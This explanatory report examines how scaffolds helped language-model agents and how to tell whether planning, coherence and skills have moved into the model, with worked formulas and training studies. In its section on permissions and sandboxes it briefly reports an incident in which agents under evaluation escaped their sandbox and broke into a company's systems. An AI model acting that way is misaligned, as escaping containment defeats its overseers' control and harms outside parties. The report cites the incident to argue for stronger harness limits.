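# Whether language models have internalised long-horizon coherence and agentic skills

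## What did scaffolding do for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The best-known kind is the coding agent, which reads and edits files and runs tests. Other agents search the web or operate a phone. The software and fixed prompts around the model are called its scaffold, or often its harness. In the agents of 2022 to 2024, the scaffold did a large share of the work by splitting tasks into steps, keeping notes and checking results. Since 2025, many developers have said that newer models do much of this without help. This may well be true of some of these jobs and not others, so this section begins with the jobs themselves.

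### From model to agent

By itself, a language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or load a web page, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next except its weights, the numbers set during training. Anything else that influences its output has to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

The scaffold runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, and the model replies with either an ordinary message or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and specifies its inputs. As Thoughtworks' *What is an AI agent harness?* explains, the scaffold, rather than the model, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as new context, so that the model can act again. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes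 such a loop as common to all AI agents.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a small invoicing program that prints wrong totals. The scaffold is a plain loop with two tools, one that runs commands and one that edits files. The first call gives the model the request and descriptions of the tools, and the model outputs a command to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs the command and adds the printout to the record. One test failed because the total was 100 instead of 120. On the second call, the model receives the whole record and outputs a command to display the file that computes totals. The file adds up the prices but leaves out the tax, so on the third call the model outputs an edit. On the fourth, it runs the tests again, and they pass. On the fifth, it writes a short message to the user with no tool call, and the loop ends. The scaffold did not draw up a plan, and it would not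 have caught the mistake if the model had declared success straight after the edit without rerunning the tests.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put the same process in notation. At step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ and takes an action *a*ₜ according to a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given context. The context is the whole history up to that point:

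*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

In the invoice example, *c*₅ holds five observations and four actions. A job that takes a day may produce thousands of each and fill the context window.

Larger windows have eased this problem but not removed it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of agent design, reports that windows have grown from about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) to more than 100,000, but that models retrieve facts much less accurately from the middle of a long text than from other parts. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) adds that developers pay each time a model reprocesses an old tool result.

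Scaffolds therefore remove older material from the model's context window. In compaction, the scaffold replaces the earlier parts of a run with a summary, and the same run continues. In a context reset, it starts a fresh run with an empty window and a written handover. Anthropic found compaction insufficient for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as the window filled. The company's engineers call this habit "context anxiety", and it could persist after compaction. A reset stopped it, but required a handover note complete enough for the next run to pick up the work.

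### The jobs that scaffolds took on

Between 2022 and 2024 developers built scaffolds that did far more than run a loop and trim its history.

Some scaffolds did the planning for the model. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents and their training, gives the example of LLM+P, in which the language model only translated the user's request into a formal planning language. A conventional planning program then worked out the steps. The resulting plans were easy to verify, but somebody had to describe each new domain in formal terms, and a mistake in that description made everything after it wrong.

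Other scaffolds managed the model's memory. MemGPT borrowed its design from computer operating systems. It kept the information in current use inside the context window, moved the rest to outside storage and swapped items between the two as the task changed. This freed space in the context window but made the agent dependent on retrieval. Wrong records distracted the model, and Zhou and colleagues observe that when the scaffold failed to retrieve a record the model needed, the system behaved as though that record had never been stored.

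Self-Refine made the model check its work by prompting it to write a draft, criticise it and revise it in a fixed cycle. Such cycles reduced errors in question answering and debugging. Sang and colleagues note that the cycles still depended heavily on the model's ability to judge its own work, so a model that could not tell a good answer from a bad one gained little.

MetaGPT used written procedures to assign several copies of a model roles on an assembly line and to specify how each should hand its work to the next. Current scaffolds more often keep procedures in skill files, which the model reads when a task requires them.

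Scaffolding could even determine which tools were used. Early AI search services such as Perplexity expanded the user's query, retrieved documents and generated an answer in a fixed sequence, so a programmer had decided in advance that a search would happen and when. In the invoice example, by contrast, the model decided at every step whether to run a command, edit a file or stop.

### ReAct and AutoGPT

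The plain loop goes back to ReAct, a prompting method that Yao and colleagues presented in October 2022. They gave a frozen model, Google's PaLM-540B, one to six worked examples in which a person had written thoughts between actions. Formally, they expanded the set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the set of all pieces of language. An action from *L*, called a "thought", does not affect the outside world or return an observation. It is only added to the context, where it can guide later steps.

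For factual questions, the model had tools to retrieve the first five sentences of a Wikipedia article, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, and submit an answer. On FEVER, a test of fact-checking, ReAct reached 60.9% accuracy, against 56.3% for reasoning without tools and 58.9% for acting without written thoughts. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, ReAct got 27.4% exactly right, against 29.4% for reasoning alone. The gains were larger in interactive settings, where ReAct beat systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

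Yao and colleagues read samples of failed runs on HotpotQA. Without tools, the model had invented facts in 56% of its failures; with ReAct, it did so in none. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and in one frequent pattern the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions. ReAct gave the model access to facts but no way to notice that it was stuck.

Researchers disagree about what the written thoughts contributed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports tests in which the gain came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, rather than from mixing thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. In those tests, changes as slight as swapping in synonyms made ReAct perform worse. Yao and colleagues had described ReAct as robust to the choice of examples. Both claims can be true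 if their examples varied but stayed close to the task. In that case, their results showed much less about planning in general than they seemed to.

In the spring of 2023, two open-source projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, gave the loop far more freedom. They added a task queue, lasting memory and web access, and the user supplied little more than a goal. Zhou and colleagues credit them with showing that even a simple harness could sustain behaviour that no single prompt could. However, both projects performed tasks poorly. McAteer (2026) explains this in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* by calculating that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.5% of its steps right. In his view, a loop multiplies a model's existing abilities and errors but adds no new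 ability.

The 95% figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that every error is independent and fatal. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. The loops that Yao and colleagues observed suggest that models of that period often could not do this, and a task queue does not help if the model fills it with bad tasks.

Evidence from the time is thin but points the same way. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, tested agents of this type on WebShop and ALFWorld with several models, including GPT-4. The agents performed significantly better when a second system, trained on examples of the task, suggested actions. The model's choice of the next action was evidently one of the weak points. *AutoGen* (2023), a paper on a rival framework, reports that AutoGPT struggled with tasks that had complex rules and was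 hard to instruct on how to use a web-browsing benchmark. It attributes the first difficulty to AutoGPT's limited extensibility, which is a fault of the scaffold, so the models may not be the only cause.

McAteer recounts how developers of coding products in 2023 and 2024 put a person back in charge of the loop, and how an early version of Devin, an agent that tried to work alone, completed only about 15% of the tasks in an outside test. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, which let the model run the loop again and gave it a command line and access to files. This time the approach worked well enough to sell. McAteer concludes that models had become capable enough to run the loop. This is a plausible account of the timing, though he draws his two curves of progress by eye.

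### Making up for weaknesses and enforcing limits

If he is right, some of the older scaffolding had become unnecessary. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues more generally that scaffolds encode assumptions about what a model cannot do on its own, and that these assumptions become outdated as the model improves. The planners, memory stores and review cycles described above all rest at least partly on such assumptions. A developer can test whether a component is still needed by switching it off and checking whether results on the same tasks get worse.

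Permissions and sandboxes serve a different purpose, which is to restrict what an agent may do, however capable it is. A permission rule sets which files an agent may change or which actions need a person's approval. A sandbox is a closed-off computing environment that confines the effects of the agent's actions. Thoughtworks' *Engineering the harness* contrasts a prompt that asks an agent not to alter code, which is fragile, with a scaffold that gives it only tools that read, which leaves it no means of writing. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction in terms of probability, saying that training makes unwanted behaviour less likely, while a rule at the interface blocks a forbidden call every time. This is true only if the rule is correct and the barrier holds.

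More skilled agents still need such limits, and may well need them more. Vaykhansky and Shaket (2026) argue in *Agent harness engineering* that better models call for stronger harnesses. They cite an incident in July 2026, when agents under evaluation at a leading AI laboratory escaped their sandbox and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The same scaffolding component can compensate for a model's weaknesses and meet its operator's needs. A cap on the number of steps stops a weak model from looping forever, and it also limits the cost of running a strong one. A required test run may catch errors the model would have missed, or the company may require it for every change, whether a person or a machine wrote it. When a developer reports that a new model needs less scaffolding, it matters which purpose the removed part served.

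### Two readings of recent progress

Sang and colleagues describe a shift from relying on external scaffolding to building agentic skills into the model itself. Writing π_θ for the policy of a model with weights θ, they define the older kind of agent as *a* = *f*(π_θ), where hand-written logic *f* constrains or alters the model's output. In the newer kind, which they call "model-native", π_agent ≡ π_θ, meaning that the agent's policy is the model's policy. No working agent strictly meets this definition, since some program has to execute the tool calls. They present it as the direction in which agents are developing, and they expect a layer of software to remain, supporting the model rather than compensating for its weaknesses as it used to.

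Sang and colleagues argue that prompting is weak because it leaves a model's weights unchanged. Worked examples in a prompt make similar output more likely, but ordinary text seldom records every step of a piece of work, so a model trained on it has had little practice in the behaviour the prompt asks for and falters when the task differs from the examples. The 2024 critique of ReAct fits this account well. Reinforcement learning addresses the problem by letting a model try whole courses of action and strengthening the ones that succeed, so nobody has to write out the steps. Sang and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 for planning, OpenAI's o3 for tool use, and MemAct, a research system in which the model learns when to store or retrieve parts of its own context. They also point out that learned methods have repeatedly displaced hand-made ones in AI. That precedent is suggestive,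 but it doesn't show which parts of a scaffold will be replaced.

Sang and colleagues concede that industry sees things differently. Many practitioners describe a production agent as 90% engineering and 10% intelligence. Sang and colleagues take this ratio from a LinkedIn post. They regard the situation as temporary and date the transition to 2025–2027.

Zhou and colleagues describe a shift over much the same years from weights to prompts to the harness. They build on the work of the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, who held that a good tool changes the task and leaves the user's inner abilities alone. A shopping list, for example, replaces the difficult task of recalling items with the easy one of recognising them, without improving anyone's memory. In their account, agents have three persistent problems. They lose continuity when a session ends, which stored memory addresses. They work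 out long procedures afresh each time and so vary from run to run, which written skills address. They also coordinate poorly with other software through free-form text, which protocols address by fixing the format of exchanges between programs.

Some of Zhou and colleagues' reasons for keeping knowledge outside the model would apply even to a very capable one. Facts about a company's systems change faster than anyone can retrain a model. Several agents can share a written procedure, and an auditor can read, correct or withdraw it, none of which is easy when knowledge is spread over billions of weights. But retrieval takes time, and everything the scaffold fetches takes up room in the context window, so Zhou and colleagues would leave stable, general abilities inside the model. They also consider it significant that Codex and Claude Code, from different companies, have converged on much the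 same structure. However, sandboxes, approval steps and permissions make up a good part of that structure, and Sang and colleagues do not object to them.

The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Zhou and colleagues accept that a better model can take over work from the harness and make parts of it redundant. The papers disagree most clearly about planning. Sang and colleagues consider it one of the first abilities to move into the weights, whereas Zhou and colleagues name it as a candidate for moving further out of the model, with plans stored as lasting objects that people and other agents can inspect and revise. This is partly because Sang and colleagues are discussing the ability to make a good plan, while Zhou and colleagues are discussing where the plan is kept. A model could excel at planning and still do better with its plan in a file.

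Recent experience does not show how much of agents' improvement came from models and how much from scaffolds, because both have changed together. McAteer quotes Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, on the jump in agents' usefulness around Christmas 2025. The harness, the last stages of training and the base models had all changed, and Kaiser found it "a little hard to pin down" what had caused the jump.

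## What would it mean for a skill to be inside the model?

Kaiser's difficulty is partly a matter of definition. To divide the credit between models and scaffolds, we have to say which abilities we mean and what would count as the model having them.

### Three abilities that can come apart

Long-horizon coherence means keeping the goal, the plan and the record of the current state consistent over many steps that depend on one another. Procedural consistency means carrying out a known procedure correctly whenever it is needed, across repeated runs and within a single long run. An agentic skill is a reusable way of acting, such as debugging, searching or note-keeping, that a model can combine with others.

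Suppose the company with the invoicing program wants an agent to move all 40 of its files to a new tax library and run the tests after every edit. One model debugs well and stays coherent over the long job, finding the cause of each fault quickly and keeping track of which files remain. But it lacks procedural consistency, because it makes nine of the 40 edits without running the tests. Another model is procedurally consistent and runs the tests every time, but it loses coherence. Around file 25 it starts converting files it has already converted, and by the end it no longer follows the instruction to leave old invoices alone.

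These two models need different scaffolding. A stored list of finished files would help the model that loses track of its progress, but not the one that skips the tests, which needs a rule that blocks the next edit until the tests have run. So a model said to have internalised "agentic ability" might have internalised only debugging and none of the other skills the job requires.

### Where a to-do list can live

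Keeping track of unfinished work is a useful example because Anthropic has changed how Claude Code does it several times. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports that at launch the model needed a to-do list to stay on track. The engineers gave it a tool called TodoWrite for listing tasks and ticking them off. The model still often forgot its tasks, so they made the scaffold insert a reminder every five turns.

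The weights can encode the ability to work out what remains to be done from the record of the run. A model with this ability can then do the next step without writing a list. The list for a particular run cannot be in the weights, because they do not change during the run.

A skill can also be located in text that the model writes without being asked. For example, the model might note "12 files left" in its reasoning or in a file, then consult the note later.

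The skill can also lie in structure that outside code or prompts impose, such as the five-turn reminder. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, defines the scaffold as every part of the agent that is fixed code rather than model output. This includes the system prompt, the fixed text that precedes every call to the model. By this definition, the reminder is part of the scaffold, but the items on the list are not. The distinction is less clear when a system prompt tells the model to begin every job with a list, because the model writes the list but is following an instruction to do so. To settle the matter, a developer can delete the instruction and see whether the model still writes lists.

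As models improved, the reminders became a hindrance because they led Claude to stick to its list when it should have changed course. Anthropic replaced TodoWrite with a tool designed more for coordination between agents. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now offers its list tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones "track multi-step work without a written todo list".

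That is a developer's description of its own product. If it is correct, the imposed structure has become unnecessary, but the function may not have moved into the weights, because a model without TodoWrite can still write a list in its reasoning or in an ordinary file.

### Do a model's own notes count as internal?

The best-known argument for counting them comes from a philosophy paper, Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind*, which compares two people who want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. More generally, they hold that if part of the world functions in a way we would readily call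 cognitive if it happened in the head, it is part of the cognitive process.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind, but not every notebook would qualify. Otto rarely acts without consulting his when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, and automatically trusts what he finds. They add, more tentatively, that he consciously endorsed each entry at some point in the past. A to-do list in a model's context window can meet these conditions fairly well, since the model can draw on it at every step.

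There is also a practical reason to count at least some of what a model writes as its own. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical work showing that transformers, the networks behind current language models, cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. Each written step extends what they can compute. If nothing a model writes counted as its own, most of its reasoning would not count either, and few long tasks would be left to test.

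Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, argue against Clark that connecting a tool to a thinker, however closely, does not make the tool part of the thinking. To show what they think his view implies, they ask why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and answer on his behalf that it was coupled to the mathematician. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends Clark and Chalmers against this objection. According to her, Adams and Aizawa accept that extended cognition is logically possible and deny only that it actually occurs.

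Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, applied Otto's conditions to working agents. They gave the agents a memory store that took almost no time to read compared with a reasoning step. With a restricted context window and no store, agents built on four models recalled none of five facts. With the store, they recalled 3.6 to 4.8 on average. The agents saved up to 17 items but read the store only once per run, through a query that returned at most eight. Every fact they missed was in the store, but they didn't check it again, as Otto would have checked his notebook.

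In another trial, Khan and Lipizzi had scaffold code check the store before every action, and with the fast store the agents took no redundant actions. This arrangement satisfies Otto's conditions by construction, but the scaffold consults the store, not the model. The conditions therefore mark the border of a larger system that includes the scaffold, rather than the border of the model, and that system may well include the five-turn reminder too. Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, we can still ask how he would manage without the notebook.

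Clark and Chalmers discuss an objection more relevant to this question, which is that a person can bring real cognitive resources to any task, whereas tools are too easily lost. They have some sympathy with it but reply that reliable access is enough, so a calculator that is always at hand is part of a person's basic equipment. This reply is weaker for models, because Otto keeps his notebook with him, while the same model may be able to save files in one product but not in another.

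However, a model can carry the habit of taking notes from one setting to another. If it writes a list wherever it can, reads it at the right moments and corrects it when plans change, it has internalised the skill of note-keeping, even though the list itself is an outside aid. This line between skill and aid is partly a choice of definition. Zhou and colleagues similarly take a pragmatic view, treating the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance and declining to take up the stronger philosophical claims.

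### A working definition

A skill is internalised to the degree that the model keeps it when the scaffold is removed and when the scaffold, tools and setting are changed. Removing the scaffold means running the model with only a minimal one, a plain loop with basic tools. The degree can differ from one change to another, so the definition doesn't give a single yes-or-no answer. For example, a model might perform just as well without a reviewer but much worse with a different editing tool.

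*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a trained model internalises a harness if, in one pass, it matches the accuracy of the base model with the harness. This is easy to measure, and the paper uses it to argue that some harnesses cannot be fully internalised by a model of the same size. But a model could meet this standard on one familiar task and fail when the tools changed.

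*SkillScaffold* (2026) tested removal in a similar way, training agents with written skills available and later switching the skills off. Between an early and a later stage of training, success without the skills rose by 16.6 to 65.0 percentage points across four benchmarks. These were training tasks, chosen because the skills had helped with them, so the result shows that the agents could perform familiar tasks without the skills, but not that they could do so in a new setting. *PATS* (2026) describes a case of partial internalisation. A small model trained with written skills did better without them than one that had never had them, but giving the skills back raised its success further, to about 34%.

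A model trained entirely inside one coding product, with that product's editor, search tool and skill files, may do excellent work there without having internalised much. In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) show how a model can come to depend on its training setup in this way. They collected records in which agents had loaded a skill file and followed it, and trained models on two versions of them. One version kept the loading steps, and the other deleted them but kept the work that followed. They then tested the models on 348 tasks, each cut off just before the original agent loaded a skill, with the skill's content withheld.

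Training on the records that kept the loading steps made models request the missing skill more often. The rate rose from 16.7% to 44.5% for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and from 33.6% to 59.5% for the larger Qwen2.5-72B. The larger model's work got worse, by 0.37 on a five-point scale, because it had learned to request the skill file more than to follow the instructions in it. Models trained only on records without the loading steps requested the skill in 2.6% and 0.9% of tasks, and their work improved.

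The quality scores warrant caution because Claude Opus 4.8 both edited the training records and judged the results. The models also worked for at most three rounds with replayed tool results, so nobody saw them finish a job. In addition, the abstract reports gains of 54.4% and 24.8% for the full SkillCore method, which mixes both kinds of record, but the main results report 42.8% and 7.3%. The counts of requests for a missing skill are more reliable because they do not depend on the judge.

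Liu and colleagues also found a drawback. Models trained only on the edited records largely stopped opening skill files that held private or system-specific information, which they could not have known. The larger model asked for a skill on 7.0% of tasks involving such files, down from 65.4%. Removing skill files is therefore a fair test of whether a model has learned a procedure, but not of whether it knows facts about a particular company. Many skills also include knowing when to look something up.

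By contrast, another model might work equally well in several products, write its own list in each, and fail only when someone deletes the list halfway through. Its way of working has survived both removal and change. The deletion destroyed its record of the current state, like tearing up a page of long multiplication. By the working definition, this model has internalised coherence to a high degree, provided that it has somewhere to write. The degree is lower if it also fails in a product without storage. It is higher if the model can rebuild the deleted list by inspecting the 40 files to see which ones use the new library.

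### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists face a similar problem with people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, from performance, the use of that knowledge under the constraints of actual speech. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines. Millière and Rathkopf drop the reference to knowledge, defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

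Competence and performance can each occur without the other. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite being competent because she panics in the exam. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factors" for causes of failure that lie outside the ability under test. In one experiment they describe, researchers asked models which was the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Models often did worse on such questions than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. Answering the question required the ability to state a judgement about grammar as well as a grasp of the grammar itself. Limits on computation are another auxiliary factor. A student may fail a problem in her head but solve it with pen and paper, and a model may fail when allowed only a little written reasoning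 but succeed when allowed more.

When a scaffold raises a model's score, it may have supplied a missing competence or removed an obstacle to one that was already there. Claude Code corrects some slightly wrong field names in the model's list commands before running them, turning "task_id" into "taskId". Without this repair, a model could look worse at planning because of a spelling convention. LLM+P, by contrast, used a conventional program to do the planning itself. Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the ability in question. Spelling field names correctly is independent of planning in this sense, but working out the order of steps is part of planning.

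Not everyone accepts the distinction between competence and performance for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Katzir's view that their behaviour directly reflects their competence, so that every failure is a failure of competence. The paper itself suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This works for single sentences but is hard to apply to a 40-file job, where the steps can be done in many acceptable orders and each result changes what should come next. For agents, researchers mostly have to infer competence from performance under varied conditions, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one success or one failure is not enough to establish whether an agent is competent.

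The phrase "ideal conditions" is also open to abuse, since almost any model will succeed with enough help. Millière and Rathkopf guard against this by tying competence to generality and flexibility. A system that looks up sums in a memorised table is not competent at addition, even if every answer in the table is right. A model that can debug only with one product's tools falls short in a similar way.

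### Why every baseline is a choice

The definition may seem to ask for something impossible, because a model without any scaffold does nothing, and even a plain loop requires a developer to choose the tools, describe them and decide when to stop. Each choice suits some models better than others. For example, if one model learned to edit by replacing lines and another by applying patches, any choice of editor gives one of them an advantage.

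The programmer Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that Claude Code's system prompt had recently shrunk by 80%, and that lists of prohibitions can reduce the quality of the newest models' results. Instructions that helped one model may therefore make its successor perform worse, and "Claude Code" is not the same baseline from one year to the next. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for skill files, notes that the model chooses which skill to open, but the harness determines which folders to scan, how to present the descriptions and how many of them to include in the context.

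The benchmark addresses this by running the same 11 models in four harnesses. It compares harnesses only with the model held fixed, and models only with the harness held fixed. This can support a claim such as "this model loses ten points when it moves from this harness to that one", which does not require either harness to be neutral. The objection does rule out a success rate that belongs to the model alone. It is also a reason for the definition to require change as well as removal, because a skill that survives in several dissimilar plain loops does not depend on the details of any one loop.

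### The scaffold gap

The scaffold gap is the difference in a model's success rate on the same tasks between a richer scaffold and the minimal one:

*G* = *p*(rich) − *p*(minimal)

The gap can be negative, for example if reminders kept a capable model following an outdated plan. A shrinking gap also needs to be interpreted carefully, as a hypothetical example shows.

| | Minimal scaffold | Rich scaffold | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
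|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 60% | 30 | 1.25 |
| New model | 85% | 95% | 10 | 1.21 |

The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. The rich scaffold raises the old model's odds from 30:70 to 60:40, a factor of 3.5, which adds 1.25 to the log-odds. It raises the new model's odds from 85:15 to 95:5, a factor of about 3.35, which adds 1.21. The gap is therefore nearly the same for both models in log-odds, even though it is two-thirds smaller for the new model in percentage points.

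Measuring the gap in percentage points gives every extra task solved the same weight, wherever the model started. A company deciding whether to pay for the scaffold needs to know this gap, which is how many more tasks in every hundred the model will complete with the scaffold. But the new model fails only 15 tasks in a hundred without the scaffold, so its gap could not exceed 15 points however useful the scaffold was.

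The log-odds scale assumes that ability, difficulty and the scaffold's help add up, and that an S-shaped curve turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *s* − *d*))

Here *a* is the model's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the task and *s* is the scaffold's contribution, which is zero for the minimal scaffold. The same *s* makes a large difference in the middle of the curve and a small one near the top. On this reading, the scaffold helps the new model almost as much as it helped the old one, but the tasks have become too easy for the help to show. The assumption fails if the scaffold helps only with one kind of task, such as jobs too long for the context window. Near the top, small differences in score also change the gap a lot. If the new model had solved 93 or 97 tasks in a hundred with the rich scaffold instead of 95, its gap would be 0.85 or 1.74 respectively.

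To tell the two readings apart, researchers can give the new model harder tasks until it scores only 30% with the minimal scaffold. If the rich scaffold still adds 1.21 in log-odds, it will raise the score to about 59%, a gain close to the old gap of 30 points. If the model now does most of what the scaffold did, the gain will be much smaller.

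## How does training move work from the scaffold into the model?

A model's weights change only during training, so it can internalise a skill from its scaffold only through training. Developers can have the model imitate a scaffolded agent, have a teacher correct it on its own runs, reward it for the outcome of long runs, remove its skill files as it learns, or train it to continue working after compacting its own context. Each method trains the model to raise or lower some quantity, called the objective, and the model can often do this without learning the skill the developer intended.

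### Imitating a scaffolded agent

In supervised training, a developer runs an agent in a rich scaffold, keeps the traces of its successful runs and trains a model to reproduce the actions in them. The developer can first delete what the scaffold contributed, such as reminders and skill files, so that the student must act as the agent did but without the same help. Training then minimises

*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(*a*ₜ | *c̃*ₜ)

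where *a*ₜ is the recorded action and *c̃*ₜ is the context with the scaffold's text removed. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each recorded action. If a reminder made the agent run the tests after every edit to the invoicing program, the edited trace simply shows edits followed by tests, and the student learns to go from one to the other unprompted.

The traces may still contain references to the scaffold. An agent working with a skill file in its context often mentions the file, and *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) points out that once the file is removed, training rewards the student for citing guidance it cannot see. The paper proposes detecting such sentences and either rewriting them or leaving them out of the loss. Liu and colleagues' models had similarly learned to ask for missing skill files.

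A student may also learn to do only tasks of the length it has practised. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model trained on tasks of four actions completed all tasks of that length, but only 25% of those with eight actions and none of those with 16. Training directly on 16-action tasks largely solved the problem. A model with 1.7 billion parameters chose the right action 99.4% of the time after 100 training steps, up from 71.9% after 20. But both figures assume that every earlier action was correct, which is not guaranteed when a model works alone.

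### What has to be in the training data

Outsiders cannot easily trace such failures to their causes in a commercial model, because they do not know what it was trained on. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation avoided this problem by training models from random weights on data they generated themselves. They built an artificial world of crafting tasks about alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. The model has to combine materials into intermediate products until it has made a target item, while ignoring materials it does not need. Short tasks take one to five steps, middle-length tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more.

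Some of the models learned to output the next action directly, while others learned to write out the state transitions first, working back from the target to see which recipe applied and which ingredients were missing. On long tasks, the models that wrote out the transitions scored 42.9 percentage points higher on pass@8, the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts. On short tasks the gap was only 6.9 points. The models that answered directly learned faster and used fewer tokens, but their success levelled off sooner.

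Men and colleagues describe the better planners as having internalised a model of their world. The recipes must have been in the weights, since the models did not see them at test time. But these models also wrote out their simulation during the test, which gave them more steps to compute an answer. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of training on state transitions from the benefit of writing more.

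Men and colleagues also tested whether a model that knows each individual step can put the steps together. Models trained only on short tasks solved 93.12% of them at pass@8, but only 0.83% of middle-length tasks and no long ones. Adding 5% of the middle-length trajectories (records of complete runs) to the training data raised success on middle-length tasks to 51.88%. Long trajectories helped less, as models trained with 5% of them solved 11.46% of long tasks. The paper compares this with the 0% achieved after training on short tasks alone, but the fairer baseline is the 2.71% achieved after training on short and middle-length tasks.

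The sizes of these effects are uncertain. When Men and colleagues added 5% of the long trajectories to data that already included all the middle-length ones, average success on middle-length tasks fell from 87.66% to 41.59%. When they added 50%, it was 88.07%. It is hard to see why adding a few long trajectories should do such harm, so results may vary considerably between training runs. The near-total failure without any longer examples is clearer, and it is consistent with the four-action model's failure on 16-action tasks.

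Poor training examples hurt performance more on longer tasks. Men and colleagues mixed good ways of planning with bad ones, such as picking materials without working out what the target required. When bad patterns outnumbered good ones by two to one, the models kept some ability on short tasks but failed nearly all longer ones. Training on scaffold traces carries this risk because a scaffold with a reviewer and several retries can make a badly planned run succeed.

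### Correcting the student on its own runs

Imitation also leaves a student model unprepared for its own mistakes. The traces show the situations the teacher reached, and a student that makes a mistake soon reaches others. Suppose it makes a mistake on 1% of steps and never recovers, because no trace showed it how. It will spend an average of about 37 steps off course in a 100-step run and about 114 in a 200-step run. A student that recovered within three steps would spend only about three steps off course in the shorter run and six in the longer one.

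On-policy distillation trains the student on the situations it actually reaches. The student attempts the task itself, and at every token a teacher model supplies the probabilities it would have given to each possible next token. The teacher may be a stronger model or the same model with a skill file in its context. As Men and colleagues write the objective, training minimises

*L*(θ) = E_{τ∼π_θ} [ Σₖ Σₜ *D*_KL(*p*ₖ,ₜ ‖ *q*ₖ,ₜ) ]

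Here τ is a run, *k* counts the turns in it and *t* the tokens in a turn, while *p* and *q* are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*_KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)), is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. In a simplified example, each action is one token. After an edit, the student assigns 80% probability to making another edit and 20% to running the tests, while the teacher assigns 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36, and training reduces it by making the student more likely to run the tests.

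The formula averages over runs produced by the student (τ∼π_θ). If the student edits the wrong file in step 12, the teacher's probabilities for step 13 are computed from the state after that mistake and can show the student how to undo it. This depends on the teacher being able to recover from mistakes, and a teacher trained only on perfect runs may not be. Men and colleagues found that very few of their models' successful runs contained a wrong step, and they recommend adding training examples that begin from an error.

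Through distillation, the student seems to learn mostly a general approach to planning. One of Men and colleagues' teachers knew only alchemy and failed every livestock task, but distilling from it raised a student's average success on middle-length livestock tasks from 34.92% to 52.58%. The student already knew livestock recipes from its earlier training, and apparently learned from the alchemy teacher to use them in a more orderly way.

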